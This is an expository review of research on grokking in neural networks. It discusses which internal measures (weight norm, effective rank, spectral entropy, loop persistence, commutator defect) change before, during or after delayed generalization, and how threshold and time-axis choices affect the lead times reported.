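# Leading indicators and coincident signatures of generalization in grokking

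## What grokking is and what it means for a measure to come first

Grokking is a pattern in which a neural network fits its training examples early in training but generalizes to unseen examples only much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the pattern in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to fill in tables of arithmetic and algebraic operations after seeing only part of each table. In their best-known run, on division modulo 97, training accuracy came close to 100% in fewer than 1,000 optimization steps. Accuracy on the held-out entries barely improved until about step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to reach the same level.

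*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) points out that a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy might be about to grok or might never generalize, and that the usual loss and accuracy curves look the same in both cases. Researchers have therefore looked for a quantity inside the network that changes before test accuracy improves, and they have proposed many. Several recent papers describe their measure as predicting grokking, but "predicting" can refer to several different claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

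### A standard run

Much of this work uses a version of one experiment. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs (about 3,800) and tested it on the rest. Guessing would get just under 1% right. Each step used the whole training set, so a step is the same as an epoch, and training ran for 40,000 epochs.

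Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, while test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%. The same delay appeared across five random seeds and with other architectures and primes. The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. Nanda and colleagues saw no gap between the training and test curves when there were enough training pairs. Power and colleagues, working on a table of permutations, found that near the lower limit of 25–30% of the data, removing one more percentage point increased the median time to generalization by 40–50%.

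The optimizer was AdamW, which at every step moves the weights in a direction that lowers the training loss and also shrinks them all slightly, which is called weight decay. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, each weight *w* becomes (1 − ηλ)*w* before the loss-driven change. Nanda and colleagues used η = 0.001 and λ = 1, so every weight lost 0.1% of its size per step, and a weight that the training loss did not maintain would halve in about 690 steps. Over a plateau of thousands of steps, this is a strong pressure toward smaller weights. Their networks took much longer to grok under weaker weight decay, and did not grok at all without weight decay or some other regularization.

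This is not always true. Power and colleagues used λ = 1 in most of their experiments, but they turned weight decay off in the million-step division run to show how late generalization can come. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, find something similar in a model simple enough to solve on paper. Their data contain one weak feature that determines the answer and hundreds of irrelevant ones. The model first fits the training set with the irrelevant features and only slowly learns to use the relevant one. It groks without weight decay (λ = 0), and too much weight decay keeps test accuracy from reaching its target.

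### What happens during the plateau

Nanda and colleagues learned what happens during the plateau by first working out how the finished network does addition. It places each number on a circle, using sines and cosines at five frequencies, and adds by rotation. They then measured how much of this mechanism was present at earlier checkpoints. By epoch 1,400 the network had memorized its training pairs but had hardly any of the mechanism. From 1,400 to 9,400 the mechanism grew steadily while test loss stayed flat. Between 9,400 and 14,000 the remains of the memorized solution disappeared, the weights shrank sharply, and test loss fell. The sudden improvement on test data therefore comes during this cleanup, after the general solution has formed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) finds the same phases in networks that learn group operations, though the phases overlap somewhat.

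Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) gave the usual explanation of why one solution replaces the other in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They use "circuit" to mean an internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits, the raw scores a network assigns to each possible answer. They suppose that a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit can both fit the training data, that the memorizing one forms faster, and that the generalizing one is more efficient, producing equally large logits from smaller weights. Weight decay then shifts weight from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing one. In a small simulation, they removed these conditions one at a time. When the generalizing circuit was less efficient, test loss never fell. When both circuits formed at the same speed, test loss fell without a delay.

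The account also made testable predictions. There should be a critical training set size at which the two circuits are equally efficient, because memorizing requires larger weights with every added example, while a general rule does not. Varma and colleagues took networks that had already grokked and trained them further on sets below that size, and test accuracy collapsed. Near the critical size, they trained a network that generalized late and only partially, reaching 83% test accuracy.

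Newer work disputes some of this. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, divide a network into an encoder, which builds a representation of the input, and a readout, the last layer, which turns that representation into an answer. They find that the representation improves gradually through the plateau while the readout stays biased toward the training data. They also judge that an earlier report of grokking on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, was an artifact of an unusual training recipe. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), which reproduces the original task of addition modulo 97, argues that the delay has a different cause. In both the circuit account and the encoder account, something inside the network changes for thousands of steps while test accuracy stays flat, so an early signal is possible in principle.

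### What researchers measure

Most candidates for such a signal are complexity measures, which researchers compute from a network's weights, activations or gradients to quantify how simple or structured its current solution is.

The measure that takes the least compute is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) train a two-layer network on modular addition. The norm rises during memorization, peaks near step 340 and then declines under weight decay. Effective rank is the number of directions that a matrix uses to a substantial degree. It is computed from the matrix's singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches its inputs along different directions. If ten singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is ten.

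Spectral entropy, as Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, define it, concerns activations and leaves the weights aside. They take the activations just before the output layer, find the share *p*ₖ of the total variance that lies along each of *d* principal directions, and compute

H̃ = −(Σₖ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ) / log *d*.

The result is 1 when the variance spreads evenly over all directions and 0 when a single direction holds all of it. In a layer of 128 units, variance spread evenly over ten directions gives about 0.47.

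Description length is the size of the shortest file that could hold the network. To estimate it, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, remove detail from the weights as long as the training loss hardly changes, then compress what remains and take the file size. The local learning coefficient, a quantity from singular learning theory, measures how quickly the volume of nearby weight settings with almost the same loss shrinks as the allowed difference in loss gets smaller. A low value means that a large volume of settings around the solution has almost the same loss. According to *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), Hoogland and colleagues have used the coefficient to identify stages of training after the fact.

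Another family of measures counts the linear regions of networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. Such a network computes a linear function inside each of many small regions of its input space. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) tracks how dense these regions are around data points during training, and *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) formally defines this density as an average over the data distribution.

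Some losses isolate a known circuit. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss after keeping only the five frequencies used by the final network in the model's output, and again after removing only those five. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. This suits explanation better than forecasting, because at epoch 3,000 nobody yet knows which five frequencies to keep. Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had no general way to predict when the transition would happen.

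These measures are not interchangeable. Doubling all the weights doubles the norm but can leave spectral entropy unchanged if a later layer normalizes the activations. Weight decay can shrink the weights without making the network simple because, as DeMoss and colleagues observe, small weights can still hold fine detail. A finding about "complexity" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

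### Leading, coincident and lagging

Economists faced a similar sorting problem with business cycles. In the 1930s, Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns of the US National Bureau of Economic Research classified statistical series by when they change direction relative to recessions and recoveries. Permits for new housing tend to fall before a recession starts, so they are a leading indicator. Industrial production falls along with the economy, so it is a coincident indicator. The average length of unemployment keeps rising after a recovery has begun, so it is a lagging indicator.

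In a training run, generalization corresponds to the turn in the economy. The grokking time, T_grok, is the first step at which test accuracy passes a stated threshold, and the memorization time, T_mem, is the first step at which training accuracy does. The onset of a measure is the step at which it meets a stated criterion for having begun to change. Its lead time is T_grok minus the onset, which is negative if the measure begins to change after T_grok. Thresholds vary between studies. The weight-norm paper by Truong and colleagues uses 90% test accuracy for grokking, and the entropy paper by Truong and colleagues uses 99%.

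A leading indicator is a measure that changes before generalization and improves forecasts of whether or when generalization will happen. A coincident signature changes together with generalization and gives no usable advance information. A lagging signature changes mainly afterward. A leading indicator must improve forecasts as well as change early because some measures drop in every run, whether or not the network later generalizes, and the drop alone doesn't help predict whether it will.

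Published studies report measures that change before, during and after grokking. In all ten runs behind the entropy paper's main result, spectral entropy fell below about 0.609 before T_grok, by 1,020 steps on average, so it is at least a candidate leading indicator. In the experiments of DeMoss and colleagues, description length falls as generalization occurs and stays high in unregularized networks that never generalize. Effective rank is harder to classify. Yunis and colleagues reported that networks reach low-rank solutions at the moment of grokking. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, trained well past that moment and found that the rank of the embedding, the matrix that turns each input number into a vector, settles at least 10,000 steps after grokking.

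Whether effective rank lags grokking can depend on the network. In one of Truong's transformers, 87% of the fall in effective rank was complete by T_grok. Adding only LayerNorm, which rescales activations to a standard size, reduced that figure to 25%. Effective rank therefore lags only in the second network if we judge by when most of the change happens, but it lags in both if we judge by when the change ends.

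### Four claims behind "it predicts grokking"

A paper that says a measure predicts grokking may mean any of the following:

1. The measure moves earlier than test accuracy.
2. Knowing the measure improves a forecast of whether, or when, a run will grok.
3. Changing the measure changes the grokking time.
4. The measure carries the whole effect of some treatment, such as weight decay, on the grokking time.

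Moving earlier is the easiest to show and the weakest. By definition, training accuracy rises before test accuracy in every run that groks, but it also reaches 100% in runs that never generalize. Power and colleagues trained networks on the operation *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97 with up to 95% of the table in the training set, and the networks memorized it without generalizing within their budget of steps. Spectral entropy may share this problem to some degree, because it also collapses in multilayer perceptrons (networks without attention) that do not grok. The entropy paper concludes that the collapse is necessary for generalization in its setting but not sufficient.

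A quantity can also improve a forecast without changing during training. The share of the table used for training is fixed before the first step, so it has no onset and no lead time. It can still help forecast T_grok, because on permutation tables each percentage point removed from the training share increases the time to generalization by 40–50%. A new measure is useful for forecasting only if it improves on forecasts made from information like this, which is available before training.

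A barometer's reading falls before a storm, which helps a forecaster, but pushing the needle back up doesn't change the weather. Weight decay could put a complexity measure in the same position. If stronger decay both lowers the measure and makes grokking happen earlier, then across runs with different settings the measure would move early and forecast well, even if resetting it by hand had no effect on when the network generalizes.

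Conversely, a quantity can help determine when something happens without signaling that it is near. An oven's temperature largely determines when bread is done, but if the temperature stays constant, reading it doesn't show how close the bread is. The weight-norm paper describes a similar case. After every training step, the norm was reset to a chosen value (a "clamp"), so it could not fall before the network generalized. The networks still grokked, and the time they took varied about 19-fold with the value chosen. Among runs clamped at the same value, the norm could not have been used to distinguish those that grokked early from those that grokked late. The experiment is enough to separate causing from forecasting, although whether the norm drives grokking in ordinary training is disputed.

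An experiment that changes T_grok may also have changed something other than the measure being studied. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* summarizes work by Xu, which found that the curvature of the loss surface, in directions away from the path the weights follow, begins to rise 600–1,600 steps before generalization. Suppressing the part of the gradient that points off that path prevented grokking, but boosting the curvature did not speed it up. The first result does not show that curvature itself sets the timing, because the experiment suppressed a component of the gradient, and the second gives some reason to doubt that it does.

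The fourth claim is stronger than the third. In an invented example, weight decay reduces T_grok from 20,000 steps to 10,000. A researcher then keeps weight decay on but forces the measure to follow the same course as in the run without weight decay, and the network groks at step 14,000. Changing the measure changed the grokking time, so the third claim holds. But only 4,000 of the 10,000 steps saved came from the change in the measure, so weight decay must have saved the other 6,000 in some other way. In a real example, *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) confirms that holding the norm high slows grokking and argues that the effect runs through the scale of the logits. On that view, the norm matters only because it sets the logit scale.

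The evidence for all four claims is thin. Much of the 2026 evidence on lead times comes from preprints by one author or a small group, on small models, and mostly without independent replication. Truong Xuan Khanh is the first author of the entropy and weight-norm papers and the sole author of the one on effective rank. The entropy paper's result of ten runs out of ten has a 95% confidence interval that reaches down to 69.2%. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026), which reports false alarms as well as lead times, tests its detector on five runs that grok and twelve that do not. The entropy and weight-norm papers also reach different conclusions. The entropy paper identifies entropy collapse, not the parameter norm, as the primary driver of the delay in a one-layer transformer. The weight-norm paper concludes, mainly from a two-layer network without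 attention, that the weight norm sets the timescale. Both could be right, since the networks and interventions differ, but testing this would require both interventions on the same network.

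## Dating the transition and dating the change in the measure

A lead time is the difference between two dates, and researchers have to choose a rule for setting each one. Switching from one reasonable rule to another can change a lead of thousands of steps into a lag on the same training run.

### Dating generalization

Studies set the test-accuracy threshold for T_grok anywhere from 90% to 99%. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on modular division and measured the delay between 99% training accuracy and 98% validation accuracy. They chose 98% to avoid counting runs as grokking when validation accuracy stayed above that level for many epochs before matching training accuracy. They used a 99% threshold elsewhere in the paper to time generalization alone.

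Two of their other choices suit a study of model size but would distort a study of lead times. They record negative delays as zero, which in a study of lead times would make a measure that moved long after generalization look coincident. They also leave runs that never reached the threshold out of their average times. Those runs are censored, meaning their grokking time is known only to exceed the training budget, and dropping them makes the average too low.

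The evaluation interval limits how precise any date can be. Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, saved checkpoints every 500 steps. If accuracy first exceeds the threshold at the checkpoint for step 10,000, it crossed the threshold somewhere in the preceding 500 steps. The date of the change in the measure has the same uncertainty, so the lead time can be off by almost 500 steps in either direction.

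Accuracy also fluctuates between evaluations, so a single threshold crossing may not last. Requiring three consecutive evaluations past the threshold helps, but applying the same rule to the measure delays detection of its change. With evaluations every 500 steps, an onset dated to the first of the three can be confirmed only 1,000 steps later, so the usable lead during a run is 1,000 steps shorter than the published one.

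Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, avoid depending on individual crossings by fitting a smooth curve to all the accuracy values:

A(t) = *a* · erf(*s*(t − t\*)) + *b*

Here erf is a standard S-shaped function, t\* is the date of the midpoint, and *s* describes how steep the rise is. They fit the same form to training and test accuracy and define the relative grokking gap as t\*(test)/t\*(train) − 1. A poor fit is also a sign that the assumed shape is wrong. They say the method still needs to be extended to runs in which training accuracy jumps immediately, which is common in grokking. In both of their test cases, a linear model and a small network learning parity, test accuracy rose more gradually when the relative delay was longer. The choice of threshold should therefore matter most in the runs that generalize latest.

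### Dating the measure

There are even more ways to date the change in the complexity measure. A researcher can use the first clear departure from its earlier level, the crossing of a fixed level, the steepest change, or the point where the measure settles at its final value. The first departure gives the earliest date, but the researcher must decide how much ordinary fluctuation to allow. A fixed level, such as about 0.609 for spectral entropy, is easy to apply to a new run but may mean something different in another architecture. Researchers can identify the steepest change and the settling point only some time afterward, so neither can serve as a live warning.

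An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a network chooses between two answers. The logit margin of a test item is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, so the network is correct when the margin is positive. Its loss on the item is log(1 + e^(−margin)), which is about 10 at a margin of −10 and nearly zero at +10. The mean margin over the test items rises linearly from −10 at step 5,000 to +10 at step 15,000, and the items' margins are normally distributed around that mean with a standard deviation of 1.

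This network changes gradually, with its mean margin rising by 2 points every 1,000 steps. Test loss has fallen 10% by step 5,500 and 60% by step 8,000, but accuracy at step 8,000 is still only about 0.003% because almost every margin is below zero. Accuracy then climbs from 10% to 90% between steps 9,360 and 10,640.

By these dates, test loss leads accuracy by about 5,100 steps. But both are functions of the same margins, and no hidden process started earlier than the one that raised accuracy. The lead comes from comparing the beginning of one curve with the end of another, and it shrinks or reverses under other rules:

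| Rule for dating the fall in test loss | Step | Lead over 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% below its starting value | 5,500 | 5,140 |
| 50% below | 7,500 | 3,140 |
| 90% below | 9,820 | 820 |
| Loss below 0.01 | 12,550 | −1,910 |

The choice of accuracy threshold matters less here because the margins lie close together. Accuracy reaches 99% at about step 11,160, only 520 steps after it reaches 90%. If the margins had a standard deviation of 3, accuracy would reach 90% at about step 11,920 and 99% at about step 13,490. The midpoint is step 10,000 in both cases, which is an argument for the midpoint rule of Miller and colleagues. The accuracy curve in this example has exactly the shape they fit.

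Their linear model shows the same effect in a system that is actually trained. They count an item as correct when its squared error is below ε = 10⁻¹⁰, so accuracy equals erf(√(ε/2L)), where L is the loss. As the loss falls from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶, accuracy rises only from 0.03% to 0.8%. It reaches 50% when the loss is near 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

### Do thresholds create the jump?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made the general form of this argument in 2023, about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. As *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarizes it, the probability of a correct answer may rise smoothly with scale while an all-or-nothing score makes the improvement look like a jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted results with continuous metrics, they found mostly smooth curves. They plotted against model scale, but the same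 reasoning applies to training steps.

Other researchers dispute how much this explains. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored training checkpoints on two exam-style benchmarks by the probability of the correct answer and by the Brier score, a squared error on the predicted probabilities. On both continuous metrics, performance still improved only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also rejects the claim that the jumps disappear, and criticizes the test that Schaeffer and colleagues used to identify them. Under that test, scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size would not count as a jump.

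Thresholding cannot fully explain grokking either. If it did, test loss would improve steadily through the plateau, as it does in the margin example. In the main run of Nanda and colleagues, test loss stayed flat, so something delayed the improvement itself as well as its appearance in the accuracy curve.

Even where thresholding explains a jump, a continuous measure can give useful warning of it. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that a change that looks unpredictable on one metric may be predictable on another. They did not tell researchers to abandon thresholded metrics, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes. In the margin example, a researcher who plotted the mean margin from step 5,000 to step 6,000 could extend a straight line through it to predict the crossing at step 10,000. But anyone who can compute test accuracy can also compute test loss from the same outputs with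 almost no extra computation. Researchers should therefore credit a new internal measure only for changes that test loss would not have shown.

The two losses that Nanda and colleagues built from the network's five key frequencies are worth checking against this standard. Restricted loss keeps only those frequencies in the logits, so it measures how well the generalizing mechanism would perform alone. Excluded loss removes only those frequencies, so it measures how well the network could still perform by memorization. In the finished network, deleting the key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while deleting the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

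*A Toy Model of Universality* computes excluded loss only on the training data, because memorization doesn't help on other inputs. In its networks, excluded loss falls while the network memorizes, then rises as the network starts relying on the general solution. Restricted loss begins to fall before test performance improves.

Restricted loss moves early partly because removing the memorized components exposes progress that they hide in the full output. Comparing a loss with an accuracy does not fully explain the lead, since test loss is also continuous and stays flat for longer. The length of the lead depends on the rule used to date the mechanism. In the main run of Nanda and colleagues, the mechanism starts to grow at epoch 1,400, about 8,600 epochs before test accuracy rises, and finishes forming about 600 epochs before that rise.

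Tang and colleagues made the same split in a representative run of their own but scored it by accuracy. Restricted and excluded accuracy both followed test accuracy closely. Thresholding may have hidden early progress in that run, as it does in the margin example, but the network's two layers, normalization and much weaker weight decay may also explain the result.

The representation measures of Chou and colleagues improve gradually through the plateau and can be computed without knowing the mechanism. One of them, the critical dimension, is the smallest number of dimensions at which a random projection of the network's representations leaves the answer classes linearly separable at least half the time. Test loss can fall steadily while accuracy stays near chance, so these measures give additional warning only if they start to improve before test loss does.

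### The choice of time axis

How large a lead looks also depends on the scale of the time axis. Suppose that, in a million-step run like that of Power and colleagues, a measure changes at step 900,000 and the network generalizes at step 1,000,000. On a logarithmic axis from step 1 to step 1,000,000, which gives every tenfold increase the same width, this lead of 100,000 steps takes up less than 1% of the plot, while the 900 steps between 100 and 1,000 take up a sixth of it. Two curves that seem to move together on such a plot may therefore be far apart in computing time.

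The choice of axis can also change how sudden a transition looks. In *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024) reproduced a form of grokking that Thilak and colleagues had reported, which occurs without weight decay. On a linear axis, generalization there looked much less sudden than in a run with weight decay.

A lead given as a fraction of the run depends on when the researchers chose to stop training. A lead of 1,000 steps is 1.7% of a 60,000-step run but 0.5% of a 200,000-step run, even if nothing else differs.

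Training time can be measured in accumulated decay, which is the learning rate times the weight decay times the number of steps, or ηλt. Weight decay alone would shrink the weights to about 37% of their original size over one unit of accumulated decay. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* supports this measure by showing that training with a small weight decay first fits the data and then begins a slow drift toward smaller weights at a time of order 1/λ, which is on the order of 1/(ηλ) optimizer steps. The proof covers an idealized continuous form of training as λ approaches zero, so it is only a rough guide for AdamW with λ = 1.

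The table below shows a lead of 1,000 steps on each axis for the settings of Nanda and colleagues and those of Tang and colleagues. It uses a T_grok of 10,000 steps for the first and 17,500 for the second, which is the middle of the range in which Tang and colleagues' transformers generalized when trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 197.

| Axis | Nanda and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
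|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tenfold increases (log₁₀ steps) | 0.046 | 0.026 |
| Share of the full run | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Accumulated decay | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Over those 1,000 steps, weight decay alone would remove 63% of the weights' size under the first settings and 26% under the second. The choice of axis can reverse which network generalizes first. The network of Nanda and colleagues generalized sooner than that of Tang and colleagues when measured in steps (about 10,000 against 15,000–20,000), but later when measured in accumulated decay (about 10 units against 4.5–6). Part of that difference may come from the task and the batch size, since Tang and colleagues used a larger modulus and only 512 examples per step.

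Accumulated decay doesn't work as a measure of time in runs without weight decay, because it stays at zero. Using it also assumes that weight decay determines how soon the transition happens. Reporting training steps as well lets readers check how much a result depends on that assumption.

### Effective rank: starting to fall and finishing

Yunis and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, largely following Nanda and colleagues, and tracked the singular values of its weight matrices. They reported that the sudden drop in validation loss coincided precisely with the *onset* of low-rank behavior. In their introduction, they wrote that it coincided with the "simultaneous discovery of low-rank solutions" across all the weight matrices. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeats that wording and extends it to image classification.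 However, rank could begin to fall long before the network reaches a low-rank solution.

In a 2026 audit, Truong dated both grokking and the later settling of the embedding's effective rank. The main experiments trained a two-layer network without attention on addition or multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps. Truong held the overall weight norm at a fixed multiple of its value when an ordinary run groks, and tested seven or nine multiples per task with six random seeds each. T_grok was the first step with a median test accuracy of at least 90%. The settling time was the first step after T_grok at which the embedding's median effective rank had fallen 90% of the way from its value at T_grok to its final floor.

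The rank at grokking was typically 3 to 5 times its converged value. In the networks that grokked fastest on addition, it fell from about 50 at T_grok to about 7 at the end. The median time from grokking to settling was 18,000 steps on addition and 17,000 on multiplication, about as long as the networks had taken to grok.

Measuring the rank only at T_grok could also hide differences between networks. With the norm held at 1.00 times the reference value, the rank was 46 at grokking and stayed near 42. At 1.05 times the reference, it was 48 at grokking and later fell to about 12. The first network, which did not compress, also fell short of full generalization, at about 99% test accuracy, and Truong excluded it from the timing results.

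The lag depends heavily on the definition of settling. On addition, it was 11,500 steps when Truong required the rank to cover 80% of the remaining distance, and it rose to 24,750 steps at 95%. Truong therefore puts more weight on the claim that the lag always exceeds 10,000 steps than on any particular ratio to T_grok.

The definition also counts settling only after T_grok and measures progress from the rank at that moment, so any network whose rank has further to fall will show a positive lag. It is stricter for networks that compress early. A network that has completed 87% of its total fall by T_grok must reach 98.7% to count as settled, while one that has completed 25% need only reach 92.5%. This probably explains an odd result in Truong's sensitivity checks. Raising the accuracy threshold from 90% to 99% moved the median T_grok on addition about 4,000 steps later, which should have shortened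 the lag, but the lag grew from 18,000 to 20,000 steps.

The later compression is still real, since a fall in rank from 50 to 7 after the network has generalized is large under any definition. But comparing the end of that fall with the step where accuracy reaches 90% repeats the mismatch in the margin example, where test loss dropped below 0.01 almost 2,000 steps after accuracy reached 90%. It would be fairer to apply the same settling rule to test loss and compare the two.

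#### Has the final value settled?

Truong's rule requires a final value, which will be wrong if the run ends too early. In some networks trained with a weight decay of 0.5 and no fixed norm, the rank was about 22 at grokking and then stayed level. Much later, the weight norm roughly doubled and the rank collapsed to about 4. If training had stopped before the collapse, the rank at grokking would have looked fully converged. The audit therefore checks that the rank has leveled off before using its final value. This check catches a rank that is still falling when the run ends, but it cannot rule out a collapse after a long plateau.

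#### What LayerNorm changes

In a separate experiment with ordinary weight decay, Truong found that LayerNorm cuts the share of compression complete by T_grok from 87% to 25%. The share was 66% in the network without attention. The experiment used few seeds and only 60,000 steps, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

Why LayerNorm delays compression is unclear. One possible explanation was that it makes the network insensitive to the scale of its inputs, which would allow correct answers while the embedding still had a high rank. Truong set the criteria for this explanation in advance, then tested it with a simpler normalization that removes only the scale of each embedding vector. With this normalization, 90% of the compression was complete by T_grok, about the same as without normalization, so the explanation failed.

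The overstatement also occurs when the norm is not fixed. With ordinary weight decay, the median rank fell from 37 at grokking to 18 at convergence on addition, and from 23 to 3 on parity. The overstatement was smaller in a longer transformer sweep, where the embedding's rank at grokking was typically about 1.3 times its final value. Those transformers also grokked erratically, and only 16 of the 21 runs with a fixed norm reached 90% test accuracy.

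#### Do the two papers disagree?

Truong presents the lag as a correction to Yunis and colleagues. At least for the embedding, it corrects the claim that networks reach low-rank solutions when the loss drops, but it doesn't contradict the claim that the rank *begins* to fall then, because the audit did not date the start of the fall. The transformer closest to the one Yunis and colleagues used, with one layer and no LayerNorm, had completed most of its compression by T_grok. A departure rule would probably date that compression before grokking, while a settling rule dates it after.

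The papers also compute rank on different scales. Yunis and colleagues use the entropy of the singular values, divided by the number of singular values. Truong squares the singular values, takes the entropy and then exponentiates it. For equal singular values, a fall from 50 to 7 on Truong's scale is a fall from 3.9 to 1.9 in entropy. If settling were dated to the point where 90% of the fall is complete, Truong's rank would be 11.3 at that point when the fall is measured on his scale, but 8.5 when it is measured in entropy. The settling date would therefore be later in entropy because of the logarithm alone.

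*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* reports an independent example of late change on two tasks, SCAN, which involves turning commands into action sequences, and Dyck, which involves nested brackets. It tracks the gap between the two largest singular values of a matrix in the attention layer. On Dyck, the gap starts at about 0.03 and ends as high as 1.89, but it is still small at grokking. In control runs without weight decay, it never exceeds 0.14. The paper calls the late separation a consequence of grokking driven by continued weight decay. The timing rules out the separation as a precondition for grokking on these tasks, but weight decay could have produced it without any effect from grokking. For modular arithmetic, the paper predicts the reverse order, with the separation coming before grokking.

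### A topological signature

Tang and colleagues used persistent homology to look for loops in the network's embedding vectors. The method treats the vectors as points in space and connects points closer than some distance, then gradually increases that distance. Loops appear as points connect, and later fill in. A loop's persistence is the range of distances over which it exists. Networks trained on modular addition tend to arrange the numbers on a circle, which produces one loop with high persistence.

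In the transformers, the highest loop persistence stayed near 0.08 during memorization and rose to 0.20–0.25 with generalization. With 20% or more of the training labels scrambled, the networks did not generalize within 60,000 steps, and the correlation between the topological measures and test accuracy largely disappeared, so the signature depends on more than training time.

To compare the timing, Tang and colleagues took the change in each quantity from one checkpoint to the next and found the shift that best aligned the two series. In the transformers, changes in test accuracy came first by about 1,000 steps. Checkpoints were 500 steps apart, so this lag is only two checkpoints long. In networks without attention, the best shift was close to zero. Their plots of the lag use a related topological measure, total H₀ persistence, which reflects how far apart neighboring points are.

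They interpret the lag as two stages of learning, in which the network first finds a correct rule and then refines its geometry. A simpler explanation may be that accuracy cannot rise above 100%, so any measure that keeps improving after that point will tend to line up with accuracy at a delay. Repeating the alignment with test loss, which can keep falling, would help distinguish these explanations.

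Their lag is much shorter than the 17,000–18,000 steps for effective rank, but aligning two series of changes mostly compares when each changes fastest, whereas Truong's rule dates a change only when it is nearly over. The tasks and networks also differ. Truong suggests that the loops and the fall in rank may be separate events, but treats this as a hypothesis until someone measures both in the same runs. Those runs could also measure the synchronization of frequencies inside the network, which changes before grokking.

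*A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* (2026) found a change in the opposite direction, with total loop persistence falling across grokking in ten of twelve transformer runs on modular addition and multiplication. It computed persistence on 300 test points without rescaling them, whereas Tang and colleagues normalized their points first. Raw persistence falls when a representation shrinks, even if its shape stays the same, and the study has not shown that the fall remains after rescaling. It also compares only checkpoints with less than 50% test accuracy and checkpoints with at least 99%, so it cannot establish whether persistence or accuracy changed first.

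## Lead time and how it scales with the length of training

Effective rank and the loops in the embedding mostly settle after a network has generalized. The commutator defect, which measures how much the order of two gradient steps matters, tends to rise beforehand. Xu (2026) found this on modular arithmetic in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, also by Xu, extended the work to SCAN and Dyck, where the defect rose as much as 112,000 steps before generalization. On all three families of tasks, lead time also seemed to grow faster than grokking time, so the warning may be longest in slow runs, where waiting takes the most compute.

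### Computing the commutator defect

Start from the network's current weights θ and draw two small batches of training examples, A and B. Take a gradient step on A and then one on B, and call the resulting weights θ_AB. Then return to θ and take the two steps in the opposite order to get θ_BA. With step size η, and g_A(θ) for the gradient of the loss on batch A,

θ_AB = θ − η g_A(θ) − η g_B(θ − η g_A(θ)),

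and θ_BA is the same expression with A and B swapped. The defect is the distance between the two end points, divided by the lengths of the two steps:

D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖η g_A(θ)‖ · ‖η g_B(θ)‖).

If the gradients were the same everywhere, the order of the steps would not matter and D would be zero. Order matters when the loss is curved, because the first step then changes the gradient that the second step follows. For small η, the numerator is about η² times the length of H_B g_A − H_A g_B, where H_A and H_B are the matrices of second derivatives of the two batch losses. The η² cancels, so D hardly depends on the step size. Xu used a fixed step size of 0.001 and took the median over nine pairs of batches on modular arithmetic and five on the other tasks.

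The gradient lengths do not fully cancel. With the curvature held constant, the defect rises as the gradients shrink, as a network with a single weight *w* shows. Suppose the loss on A is *w*²/2 and the loss on B is (*w* − 1)²/2, so that the gradients are *w* and *w* − 1 and the curvature is 1 everywhere. With a step size of 0.1, starting from *w* = 3, going A then B ends at 2.53, and B then A ends at 2.52. The first steps have lengths 0.3 and 0.2, so the defect is 0.01/0.06, or about 0.17. From *w* = 2, the end points are 1.72 and 1.71, again 0.01 apart, but the first steps have lengths 0.2 and 0.1, so the defect triples to 0.5.

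Training gradients shrink as a network fits its training set, so memorization could cause some of the rise in the defect. But curvature may shrink along with the gradients, which could offset this effect. Xu treats the defect as a proxy for curvature, and plotting the gradient lengths beside it would show how accurate that proxy is.

### Lead times on three families of tasks

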